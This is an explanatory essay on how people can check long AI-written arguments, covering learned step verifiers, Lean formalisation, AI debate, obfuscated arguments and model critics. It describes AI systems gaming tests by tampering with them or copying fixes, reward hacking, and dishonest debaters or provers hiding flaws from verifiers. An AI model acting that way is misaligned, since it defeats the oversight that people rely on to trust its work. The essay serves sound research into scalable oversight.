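The evidence for the agent's stricter rules is weaker than its perfect score on invalid proofs suggests. A model reading one sentence at a time without those rules classified as many proofs correctly overall, 18 of 21, so most of the improvement seems to come from splitting the proof up. With the rules, the agent caught one more invalid proof but wrongly rejected one more valid one. The test included only ten invalid proofs, so a perfect score is compatible with an agent that accepts up to about 26% of invalid proofs in general, at the 95% confidence level. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when Sun asked it to find any flaws or gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen the problems or discussions of them in training, since they were public, but that concern applies to some extent to every model in the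 test.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) provides separate evidence that splitting an argument up helps. Language models writing proofs in a very simple formal notation often made a faulty inference, then rejected the same inference when given it alone. A step can evidently look better in the middle of a proof than it does by itself. However, the notation has no ambiguous words, so checking steps in isolation carried no risk of missing a change of meaning.

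### Training models to judge steps

A model can learn to judge steps in ordinary prose from enough examples labelled correct or incorrect. Human labels are expensive, so *LeanPRM* gets its labels from Lean instead. A language model writes a proof in which each sentence of prose has a matching line of Lean code, without seeing whether the code works. Lean then checks the code. Steps before the first failure count as correct, and the rest count as incorrect. Another model tries to filter out failures that concern only Lean's syntax. This produced about 152,000 labelled steps from 10,634 proofs. The verifier trained on them reads only the prose.

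Before training, a model with 4 billion parameters labelled every step correctly in 48% of the test proofs. Training on the Lean labels raised this to 75%, while the same amount of training on an older set of human labels raised it to 60%. Four much larger commercial models scored 72% to 80%.

In the same paper, training the small model to solve mathematics problems raised its score on such problems from 30% to 47.5%, but left its score for judging steps at 48%. This result bears directly on premise 4 and is hard to reconcile with the idea that solving and verifying are the same skill. It doesn't show that a verifier can do without solving ability altogether, since the model could already solve many problems before this training.

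The gains from the Lean labels shrink outside the test that *LeanPRM* built from its own data. On olympiad proofs graded by people, the small verifier averaged 66% across correct and incorrect proofs, against 81% to 85% for the commercial models. When choosing among 16 attempts at a problem, it picked a correct one 36% of the time, against 32% for a random choice. The labels are also imperfect. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps that *LeanPRM* had labelled as unjustified assumptions and judged 13 of them sound. A verifier trained on such labels may learn to raise false alarms, which are harmful in long arguments.

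Formal proofs avoid the problem of matching prose to code. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean's check of each formal step directly as a reward for training a model to write proofs.

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whole proofs instead. They collected 20,904 examples, mostly model-written proofs on which five verdicts from three language models all agreed, and had people check samples. Training rewarded a model for reaching the right final verdict, regardless of its reasoning. They found that this could reinforce nonsensical reasoning that happened to reach the right verdict, so they used another model to discard such cases. On 238 proofs labelled by people, their largest model was right 82% of the time, up from 73% before training.

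The smallest of their models judged 77% of the proofs correctly, but only 57% of the flawed ones. This implies that it accepted about 90% of the correct proofs and 43% of the flawed ones, so r/w is only about 2. More than half of the flawed proofs had incomplete logic. For example, one proof that Yang and colleagues collected is supposed to find all formulas with a certain property, but it lists a family of formulas and asserts without proof that there are no others. This is the missing-case problem again, and a verifier that reads the whole proof at least has a chance of noticing it. Yang and colleagues used different tests from *LeanPRM*, so the results don't settle whether judging whole proofs or single steps works better.

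### Formalisation as a way out

Formal proofs are easy to check, so the verifier could require every argument to be translated into one. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) tried this in *LeanSide* with undergraduates on a linear algebra course. Students write proofs in their own words. The system translates each step into Lean, tries to prove it, and explains in ordinary language how it interpreted the step and whether the proof succeeded.

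In 23 study sessions, students submitted 137 proofs, of which experts judged 56 fully correct. LeanSide marked 11 of these (20%) as containing an error and 4 as incomplete, so it accepted 73% of the correct proofs. It rejected 40 of the 1,020 correct steps that it had translated faithfully, or 3.9%. The proofs had eight or nine steps on average. If false alarms were independent, about 29% of correct proofs of that length would trigger at least one, somewhat more than the 20% Guo and colleagues observed. At the same rate, only about 2% of correct 100-step proofs would pass.

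Some of these false alarms came from unstated premises. For example, a student might write P = UΣV, which the class would understand as an equation between matrices. If the student didn't give the matrices' dimensions, LeanSide could treat the symbols as ordinary numbers. Other false alarms came from the limits of the fast models that LeanSide uses to prove each step, so a stronger prover should reduce them.

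Of the 95 wrong steps that LeanSide translated faithfully, only one was accepted, because the system treated it as a known fact and didn't check it. But LeanSide mistranslated another 22 wrong steps. In 12 of these, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to swap a matrix's rows and columns, and the system corrected it because the Lean version wouldn't otherwise compile. Lean could then certify a statement that the student hadn't made. Students often caught these changes by comparing LeanSide's version with their own. Their judgment agreed with the experts' on 83% of the mistranslated steps.

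Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this silent correction and tested for it on a much larger scale in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from correct solutions and had a language model alter each one to make it false. Eight systems translated both versions into Lean, and a separate program tried to prove or refute the results. All four specialised translators often turned false steps into provable statements. On the three harder sets of problems, the translator that did best on correct steps did this most often, presumably because its training had rewarded provable statements. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 did it less often.

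In one example, Cornish and colleagues took a step that starts from 3ˣ = 5 and changed the correct number, 45, to 51. The translator declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

Cornish and colleagues left out another 2,298 steps that only define symbols or set up the problem, because they contain nothing to prove. LeanSide accepts all such steps automatically. The mistaken equation for the £60 price could be a step of this kind.

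Someone who only wants to know whether the conclusion is true can ignore these intermediate translations. Once Lean has accepted a proof, the proof doesn't have to follow the original prose, as long as the final formal statement has the intended meaning. But even a short statement can be mistranslated. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that certain functions always reach a maximum. One faulty translation leaves out the condition that there is at least one point to consider, which the English sentence doesn't mention either. Another reverses the order of "for every" and "there is", which is like changing "someone is at least as tall as everyone" to "for everyone, there is someone at least as tall". The second sentence is trivially true, since everyone is as tall as themselves. According to the paper, current translation systems accept both faulty versions as valid.

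Comparing a text with its translation is hard to automate. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a test that matches the two phrase by phrase and found that phrases whose meaning depends on context remain difficult.

People can also misread what a formal proof covers. The Xena blog, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), reports that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise. In six papers from December 2026, OpenAI claims that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture has infinitely many counterexamples. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges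 on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the central theorem Lean accepted concerns just one counterexample, although one is enough to disprove the conjecture.

In mathematics, formalisation still saves the verifier a lot of work. A person has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, which may take a page, while Lean checks a proof that could fill several books. A longer proof doesn't require more informal judgment.

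The saving is smaller when the definitions are disputed, as in the proof about the best refrigerator. If the conference organiser asks for a formal proof that the new schedule will suit participants better than last year's, the model first has to define "suit". Its definition could count late talks on Friday but ignore early starts on Saturday, and Lean would still accept the proof. The organiser would have to judge the definition, which takes knowledge of the participants but not the ability to solve the scheduling problem.

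## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

Checking an argument step by step only works if somebody looks at every step. Few people would read an argument of 10,000 steps, and AI systems can write longer ones. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate as a way to avoid having to check every step. Two AI systems defend opposite answers to a question in front of a human judge, who is the verifier. One debater splits its case into a few subclaims and the other disputes one of them. The first then splits that subclaim, and so on, until the disputed claim is so small that the judge can settle it directly.

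Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One AI has written a large change to a program, and another objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first traces the function line by line. The second replies that a library the function calls doesn't behave as the trace assumes. The first cites the library's documentation. The second answers that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

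If every claim splits into ten subclaims, a debate takes four rounds to get from the main claim to one of 10,000 steps, and the judge reads only that step. However, the honest debater has to pick a false subclaim in every round. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate can settle a very large class of problems, but they assumed that the debaters have unlimited computing power and so can always tell which subclaim is false.

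### Flaws that even the author can't find

In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* on tests with human debaters and judges. They had found and fixed several weaknesses. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous phrase and decide later what it meant, so they let the opponent question a copy of that debater that didn't know which part of the argument was under attack. They found no fix for the obfuscated argument, a long, wrong argument in which no participant, including its author, can locate the faulty step.

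They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, and both debaters can quickly tell, because some tests show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, every prime number n divides 2ⁿ − 2. The number 15 doesn't divide 2¹⁵ − 2 = 32,766, which shows that 15 isn't prime without using its factors, 3 and 5. The honest debater runs a more reliable test of this kind and supplies a proof that the test is correct.

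The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, so it has none at all. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which. Anyone who could always say which could factor the number by repeatedly halving the search range. To factor 8051, for instance, they could search between 2 and 89, and at most seven correct choices between the lower and upper half would lead them to 83. For RSA-2048, they would need about 1,024 correct choices.

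The dishonest debater can also use the honest debater's reply against them, and insist that some step in the proof about the test must be wrong, without saying which.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a claim about the factors of a 617-digit number. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, that is evidence that it has none, whereas nobody would expect to find the mistake in the argument about factors, even though there is one.

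Their physics debates were harder to deal with. The questions involved situations such as icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied. The debater starts from the wrong answer and looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The subclaim must also be substantial enough that assuming it when it is false helps support the wrong answer. The debater then repeats the procedure. If ten subclaims each have an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are true is 1 in 1,024. The debater therefore almost certainly has at least one false premise to work with, and doesn't need to know which one it is.

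Honest arguments about the same kind of question looked similar. Some contained around 30 claims when less than half of the argument had been written out. When the debaters reached a basic claim, the honest one might give it a probability of almost 100% and the dishonest one 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure.

An honest debater can't always solve this by reporting how they reached the answer. An expert may have reached it quickly, using concepts and instincts that took years to develop, and the judge has no reason to trust those. Once the expert spells the case out for a layperson, it becomes long, and an error in any of its many parts could invalidate it. The judge then sees a complicated argument that one debater thinks is probably sound and the other thinks is probably flawed. Every step of an honest argument is correct, but so is almost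 every step of an obfuscated one, so examining a few steps is unlikely to show the judge which kind it is.

This is the best support for premise 2, that a wrong argument can match the right one on everything the verifier can check. Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for constructing wrong arguments, not just examples of people being fooled, and a debater who follows it can't reveal the flaw under questioning.

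### What a random audit finds

Suppose the judge ignores the debaters and checks 100 of the 10,000 steps at random, without ever misjudging one. If exactly one step is faulty, the judge has a 1% chance of finding it. In the earlier notation, a correct argument always passes (r = 1) and a wrong one passes 99% of the time (w = 0.99). If a quarter of such arguments are correct, then 25.2% of those that pass are correct, so the judge has learned almost nothing from the audit. The judge would have to check 9,500 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

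Barnes and Christiano point out that a debate is unnecessary if there is enough computing power to check that many steps. The debaters could write out their whole arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could read every line, though its errors on single steps would add up.

Random checks can work on a long argument if its conclusion is false only when many steps are faulty. If at least 500 of the 10,000 steps must be faulty, the same 100 checks find a faulty step in more than 99% of wrong arguments. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust a large argument only if a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument is small enough or because it takes many flaws to make it fail. They believe that many important decisions can't be justified by such arguments.

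### A loss of completeness

A judge who can't tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones can stay sound by rejecting every long argument that a single missed flaw could overturn. The verifier that rejects everything is also sound, but this judge still accepts short arguments and long ones with enough evidence to survive a missed flaw. The judge is less complete as a result, because some questions may have no correct argument of either kind.

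*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced a form of debate designed to cope with obfuscated arguments. In the comments, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether such arguments are a problem. Jacob Pfau, who has also worked on debate with Irving, asked whether Barnes had known all along that they threaten only completeness. Barnes replied that this had always been the idea. The problem in 2020 was how to tell a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and Barnes had never denied that a judge could stay sound by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated.

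How much this problem matters depends on how many questions have only long, fragile arguments. Barnes mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without seeing any translations. It may translate a sentence correctly because of patterns across millions of others, which no compact argument could convey to a judge. Claims that something is absent are another likely case. The claim that a law of 10,000 clauses gives no official unlimited power is true only if every clause is harmless, since a single clause can grant such power. But Barnes thought the honest debaters of 2020 might have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

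Experiments have so far revealed little about how common the problem is. Irving said in the same discussion that the studies since 2020 had been too weak in various ways to detect it. Several 2026 experiments address other aspects of debate. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps weak judges reward stronger models on tasks with known answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports less reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring) but leaves fuzzy tasks with no automatic check to future work. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is about biases in judges.

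The finding of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is encouraging for human judges. However, its debaters had three rounds and a word limit, which leaves little room for an argument of thousands of steps. Barnes would like to see experiments with well-trained judges who study each question in depth. These judges should reach the right answer with very high reliability, not just more often than some baseline.

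### Writing out every step

An obfuscated argument depends on subclaims that nobody has expanded. In 2024 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras eliminated such subclaims with doubly-efficient debate, in which the prover writes out the complete argument, down to steps that a person can judge. The opponent reads all of it and disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. The trick with RSA-2048 fails under these rules because the dishonest debater would have to write a line for each of more than 10³⁰⁰ possible factors.

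People may disagree about a step, so there is also a version with probabilities. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, set it out as follows:

1. For each step, the prover states the probability that the answer is "yes", given the earlier steps it depends on.
2. The two debaters jointly draw a random number, which neither can control, to turn this probability into a "yes" or "no" for later steps to use.
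3. The opponent can stop the debate at any step and object that the probability is wrong.
4. The judge then samples answers for that step alone, by asking for human judgments if the step calls for them. The prover loses if the average is too far from the stated probability and wins otherwise.

If the opponent never objects, the answer at the last step stands.

The number of human judgments needed grows with how sensitive the final answer is to small shifts in those judgments, but not with the length of the argument. The constants in the proof make that number impractically large. Even when a shift in the judgments changes the final probability by no more than the size of the shift, the formula gives millions of judgments for the one disputed step.

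Premise 2 is false for a judge with this kind of help, because an opponent who can judge single steps will find the faulty one by reading. But the model has to write out every step, and the opponent has to read them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to making programmers document how and why every piece of their code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A model that reached its answer by a shortcut learned from vast amounts of text might never finish writing out such an argument.

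### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover–estimator debate leaves most subclaims unexpanded and gives the opponent an easier job. The opponent, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. A round goes like this:

1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each subclaim.
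3. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.

In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining claim. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it correctly identified whether the estimator's probability was too high or too low, and loses if it got the direction wrong. In earlier rounds, the prover earns smaller rewards by finding inconsistencies between the estimator's probabilities for a claim and for its subclaims.

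Suppose the prover's argument needs ten subclaims to be true, and exactly one is false, but nobody knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 90%. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it has nine chances in ten of gaining 0.1 and one chance in ten of losing 0.9. Its average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover does no better by saying an estimate is "too high". It can gain only if it knows more about some subclaim than the estimator does, and in an obfuscated argument it doesn't.

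Now suppose all ten subclaims are true and the estimator is the dishonest one. It can give the same probabilities, as if exactly one subclaim were false. This implies that the main claim is certainly false when it is actually true, yet the prover can only point to a subclaim whose probability is off by ten percentage points. If that subclaim splits into ten more, the estimator can spread the error over them, one point each. After four rounds the error is a hundredth of a percentage point, and the judge has to tell a step that is certainly true from one that is 99.99% likely to be true. The random audit of 10,000 steps had the same difficulty.

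An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if the main claim has at most a ρε chance of being flipped whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being flipped from its correct answer. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of flipping each one can be enough to make the main claim certain to flip.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies do. A critic has to discredit at least ten of the 40 to remove the majority, so the conclusion is certain to be wrong only if the supporting studies have, on average, at least a one in four chance of being wrong. ρ is therefore 4, and it would still be 4 with 6,000 studies if two thirds of them supported the drug. When subclaims must all be true, ρ grows with their number.

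Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the following about a debate with d levels of subclaims:

- Completeness: a prover that can answer every subclaim correctly and has a ρ-stable argument can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- Soundness: for any prover, some estimator with a limited amount of extra computing power can hold the prover's average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions it answers correctly. This is true even if the prover's arguments are unstable.

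With ρ = 4 and d = 4, an honest prover with stable arguments is guaranteed a reward of at least 1/1,024, while a prover that is wrong about 30% of the questions can't get much more than 0.7/1,024. Training with this reward therefore favours correct answers.

This guarantee is weaker than full robustness. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be misled about a particular one. The estimator must also be matched to the prover, whereas a fully robust verifier must withstand every prover without changing. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, since the procedure for constructing it uses the true answers. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

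The theorem in the 2025 preprint was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the correction. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a subclaim is true given that the earlier ones are. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. The two probabilities can differ widely. If exactly one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, each has an overall probability of 90%, but the tenth has a probability of zero given that the first nine are true.

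Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments that exist only in a fragile form, so it rejects both, even if both debaters know the right answer. The researchers accept losing the correct arguments for the sake of safety. Barnes had said that the 2025 version of the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020.

### Why fragile arguments are hard to accept

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimates with random sampling. The prover states which subclaims are true, and the opponent calculates the argument's fragility, ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the prover has to defend it in the next round.

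Suppose a prover says that two thirds of the papers in a field support some claim, when in fact most don't. The prover must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, so a paper picked at random from those said to support the claim has at least a 1/4 chance of being misreported. If the prover had instead said that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the majority. The opponent would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so the rules make the prover lose for using such an argument.

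Over d rounds, the opponent catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and four rounds, this bound is 1/256, so the opponent has a 95% chance of catching the false answer at least once in 766 runs. If each claim has 99 subclaims, the full argument contains about 96 million steps.

Unlike the guarantee for prover–estimator debate, this one applies to every question and every prover. On questions with stable arguments, it comes very close to full robustness, and neither the judge nor the opponent has to know the answer or even which subclaims are false. But it assumes that human judgment is right about the final small claim and that everyone agrees beforehand on how subclaims combine. In an informal domain, people may well dispute whether a majority of papers should settle the matter.

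Li and colleagues also prove a limit on checkers that can see the whole argument and ask for human verdicts on individual steps, but have no other information about what those verdicts will be. If every split in the argument has a fragility of at least ρ and the checker asks about m steps, there is another set of verdicts for which the conclusion is false, yet the checker's chance of accepting changes by at most m/ρ^d.

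If an argument has 10,000 steps that must all hold, and it is split ten ways in each of four rounds, then ρ^d is 10,000. A checker that queries 100 steps can therefore get r and w at most 0.01 apart. The random audit already achieves this difference, so no cleverer choice of steps does better in the worst case. To be right 99% of the time, the checker must query at least 9,800 steps.

This is the nearest thing to a proof of premise 2. The right and wrong arguments can be identical word for word and differ only in whether some steps are true. But the theorem is about a checker with too little time, and premise 2 is about a verifier that lacks the answer. With 10,000 questions the checker can tell the arguments apart, although it may have had no chance of finding the right one by itself.

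The limit also depends on treating human judgment as a black box, so that the only way to learn a verdict is to ask for it. People who understand a subject often have a good idea of where a mistake would be. Barnes sees this as the difference between the two arguments about RSA-2048. Mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly judge whether a step in the proof about the primality test is right, but they have no similar concepts for choosing between ranges of possible factors. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can detect when debaters have this kind of understanding and so accept some long and fragile arguments. Li and colleagues agree that progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption, though they think it implausible that anyone could, in effect, read the code that implements human judgment.

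Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. Premise 2 would then apply only to arguments that are long, fragile and hard to formalise, such as an argument that a law of 10,000 clauses gives nobody unlimited power. A judge who can read only 100 clauses has to reject that argument or take it on trust. A team of lawyers with enough time could still settle the question by reading every clause, without knowing the answer beforehand.

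## The cost of hiding a flaw and the cost of finding it

A publisher can post a 256-bit hash of a file so that readers can check their copies. There are more possible files than hashes, so some altered file must have the same hash as the original. Readers can rely on the hash anyway, because finding such a file by trial and error takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

Premise 2 is similarly only the claim that a matching wrong argument exists. That matters little in practice if no prover has the resources to find it, or if a verifier can easily expose the wrong arguments that provers do find. This reply requires soundness only against provers with limited resources, rather than against every possible prover.

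Nobody can calculate how much work it takes to hide a flaw in an informal argument, the way cryptographers can for trial and error on a hash. Barnes and Christiano's recipe for obfuscated arguments suggests that hiding a flaw sometimes takes little work. The case for the reply therefore depends on each side's general advantages and on experiments in which people and models look for flaws.

### Advantages on each side

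A dishonest prover has to get a flawed argument past every check, because the verifier can reject it after finding a single flaw. If ten independent checks each have a 30% chance of catching the flaw, the argument passes all ten about 3% of the time. Real checks often miss the same flaws, so the actual rate would be higher.

There are also fewer ways to go wrong in judging a step than in writing one. Arkoudas and Batzoglou give the example of a model that wrongly rejects one correct step in 1,000, which would accept a correct 60-step proof 94% of the time. If a model instead has to fill in 60 blanks in a proof and gets one in 100 wrong, it completes the proof correctly only a little more than half the time. They are optimistic about spotting errors only in average wrong proofs, not in ones that an adversary has selected.

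A verifier can also ask for more detail. The conference organiser can ask the model for evidence that participants dislike late talks on Friday, and the model may cite a survey that the organiser can look up.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes training a model to repair software. The team used tests to check whether each repair worked, but some attempts passed by copying the original repair from the internet or tampering with the tests. This cheating wasn't visible in the final code, so the team also monitored the commands the model ran. With this monitoring and a filter for badly specified tasks, the share of tasks the model passed by cheating fell from 29% to 0.6%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40% to 61%.

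A verifier can save time by checking every argument briefly and only the most doubtful ones at length. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 arguments, then ten hours on each of the 20 most doubtful, takes about 370 hours, while spending ten hours on every argument would take 10,000. The saving depends on wrong arguments looking doubtful after ten minutes, and a dishonest prover will try to write wrong arguments that look sound.

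The prover needs to succeed only once. If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong arguments, a prover who can submit 300 different ones has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The verifier can limit attempts, but honest provers sometimes need several too.

The prover also chooses where to put the flaw. A reviewer with 100 hours to check a program of 1,000 functions has six minutes for each, while someone hiding a flaw can spend a day on one function. A prover who knows the verifier well can choose a type of flaw that the verifier tends to miss. In tests by Kong and colleagues, for example, GPT-5.5 often overlooked some types of error that it rarely made itself.

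A claim can take much less work to make than to refute. A prover can assert in one sentence that a law of 10,000 clauses gives nobody unlimited power, and a reader may need weeks to find the clause that gives someone that power. If the verifier refuses to accept bare assertions, it also rejects true ones when the prover lacks the resources to write out the support.

### Wentworth's program and Christiano's pile of sand

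As an example, Wentworth noted that it is easy to write a program that stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it stops. One hard case is a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops only if it finds one. Running it for a year without finding a contradiction wouldn't show that it never stops.

Christiano replied that the same is true of making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Making a 12-inch pile is easy, but deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies takes precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means. A customer can avoid the problem by asking for a taller pile, just as someone who receives a puzzling program can ask for a clearer one.

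This answers the example as it stands, since a verifier that can send work back only has to recognise some of the good programs. Another participant added that checking an answer can't be harder than finding it if the verifier may choose what counts as an argument. At worst, the verifier can ignore the argument and solve the problem itself. Such a verifier saves no work, so checking could still be as hard as finding the answer.

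When Wentworth raised the threat of adversaries, Christiano asked for an example of software with a flaw that is hard to confirm even after someone reports it. Wentworth thought people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so the lack of known examples was weak evidence that they were rare.

Christiano suggested studying cases where the facts can settle a disagreement. If Alice says a program is insecure and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by breaking in. He also suggested measuring the difficulty by looking for flaws that take one hour to confirm, then 10, then 100. This is more useful than asking whether some flaw is impossible to confirm, because the debate is about how hard it is to hide a flaw compared with finding it.

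Breaking into a program can show that it has a flaw, but not that it has none. A reader of the exchange pointed out that someone can confirm and fix one reported flaw after another without learning whether any remain. The verifier accepts the program once the critic stops finding flaws, so the verifier's soundness depends on the critic being able to find any flaw the prover can hide.

### Bottles, chairs and unfinished code

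The argument continued in the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, pointed out that he could tell whether a water bottle leaks or a pepper grinder grinds without knowing how to make either. Wentworth answered with the example of a desk and chair that hold the user's neck at an awkward angle. The user adjusts without noticing, gets a sore neck later, and has to work out why.

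Both examples are convincing because they concern different properties. People can judge a leak at once, but may not know that the height of a screen matters. Xu argued that people benefit from being able to check the easy properties, and Wentworth argued that provers will satisfy those and neglect the rest.

One participant said that code is harder to check at some stages of a project than at others. A colleague's half-finished step is hard to judge because it belongs to a plan that only the colleague knows. The finished feature takes much less time to review than to build, but people may have to use it for months before it becomes clear whether it was the right feature to build. An engineer with 45 years' experience gave supersonic airliners, zeppelins and hydrogenated vegetable oil as further examples of ideas that looked good until people had built and sold them.

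Christiano's side shows that checking often saves a lot of work, especially when the verifier can demand clarity and critics can demonstrate flaws. Wentworth's side shows that a verifier can easily check many properties and still miss one that matters because it doesn't know to look for it. Neither side measured what happens when a skilled prover hides a flaw and a skilled critic looks for it.

### Early critics for summaries and code

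OpenAI's first experiments with model critics tested part of Christiano's case. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models to criticise summaries of short texts. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the summary should mention the setting is a video game. A reader can confirm this by finding the name Minecraft in the story.

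People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone. When the summaries were deliberately misleading, people who had critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often. However, the texts were short enough for a person to read in full, so the critiques could at most keep readers from overlooking something.

Stronger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Fewer than 15% of the weakest models' summaries had no flaw that people could find, compared with more than 30% of the strongest models'. The stronger models were also better critics, and their skill as critics grew faster than the difficulty of criticising their work. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this would always hold. Elasky and colleagues cite later work on four oversight games, including one with hidden backdoors in code. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the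 overseen system grew stronger.

For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues paid programmers to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and to make sure that a model critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. They then compared their trained critic, CriticGPT, with other paid programmers, who had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and took about 50 minutes per review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs than these programmers did.

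One CriticGPT example shows how much easier it can be to confirm a flaw than to find it. A program is supposed to open only files in the folder "/safedir", so it checks that the file's location starts with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that an attacker could give another folder a name that starts the same way. Once told this, a reader can easily confirm that "/safedir-old/passwords" passes the check, but many readers would not have thought of it themselves.

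Critics also report bugs that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that a longer list of complaints was more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include false or trivial complaints. People working with CriticGPT made fewer of these than the model alone, but more than people working without it.

In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in training examples, mostly not code, that one person had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second person agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second person rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. The comparison favours CriticGPT somewhat, since the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. About three quarters of its reports did not reveal a serious problem.

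McAleese and colleagues used short programs and did not study bugs that spread over many lines. Those bugs resemble the hardest informal arguments to check, such as ten safety papers that all depend on one doubtful assumption.

### Sensing a flaw without being able to name it

A critic can help a verifier only if it can describe what is wrong. To test whether their models could do this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two answers to the same question, then chose between them using two methods. In the first, the model scored each answer for whether it contained flaws. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, and people judged how serious the reported flaw was.

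For summaries, the scores led to better choices than the critiques did, and the gap was about the same at every model size. On addition problems and a reading test, the critiques did better. Saunders and colleagues suspect that their models had relevant knowledge about the summaries that didn't appear in the critiques. A model might also have scored summaries by clues such as writing style, without detecting any particular flaw.

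In either case, the score contains nothing the verifier can check. If the verifier rejects an answer because of the score, it has to trust the critic much as it would otherwise have to trust the prover. Asking the critic for an explanation doesn't fully solve this, because a misleading critique of a good answer can look just like a good critique of a bad one.

Finding a flaw can depend heavily on knowing where to look. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) reports that when language models were asked about a faulty proof in a 1985 paper by the economist Jean Tirole, their first response was always that the proof was correct. The error came out only because the person asking already knew which part was suspect. The models made that suspicion easier to check but did not come up with it.

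Models do find many flaws without such hints. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. In one broad category of error, the best systems caught 82% in astrophysics and 84% in machine learning. Two reviewers built specifically for machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of all the errors in either field. Most systems caught fewer subtle errors than blatant ones, which would favor a prover who works to hide a flaw.

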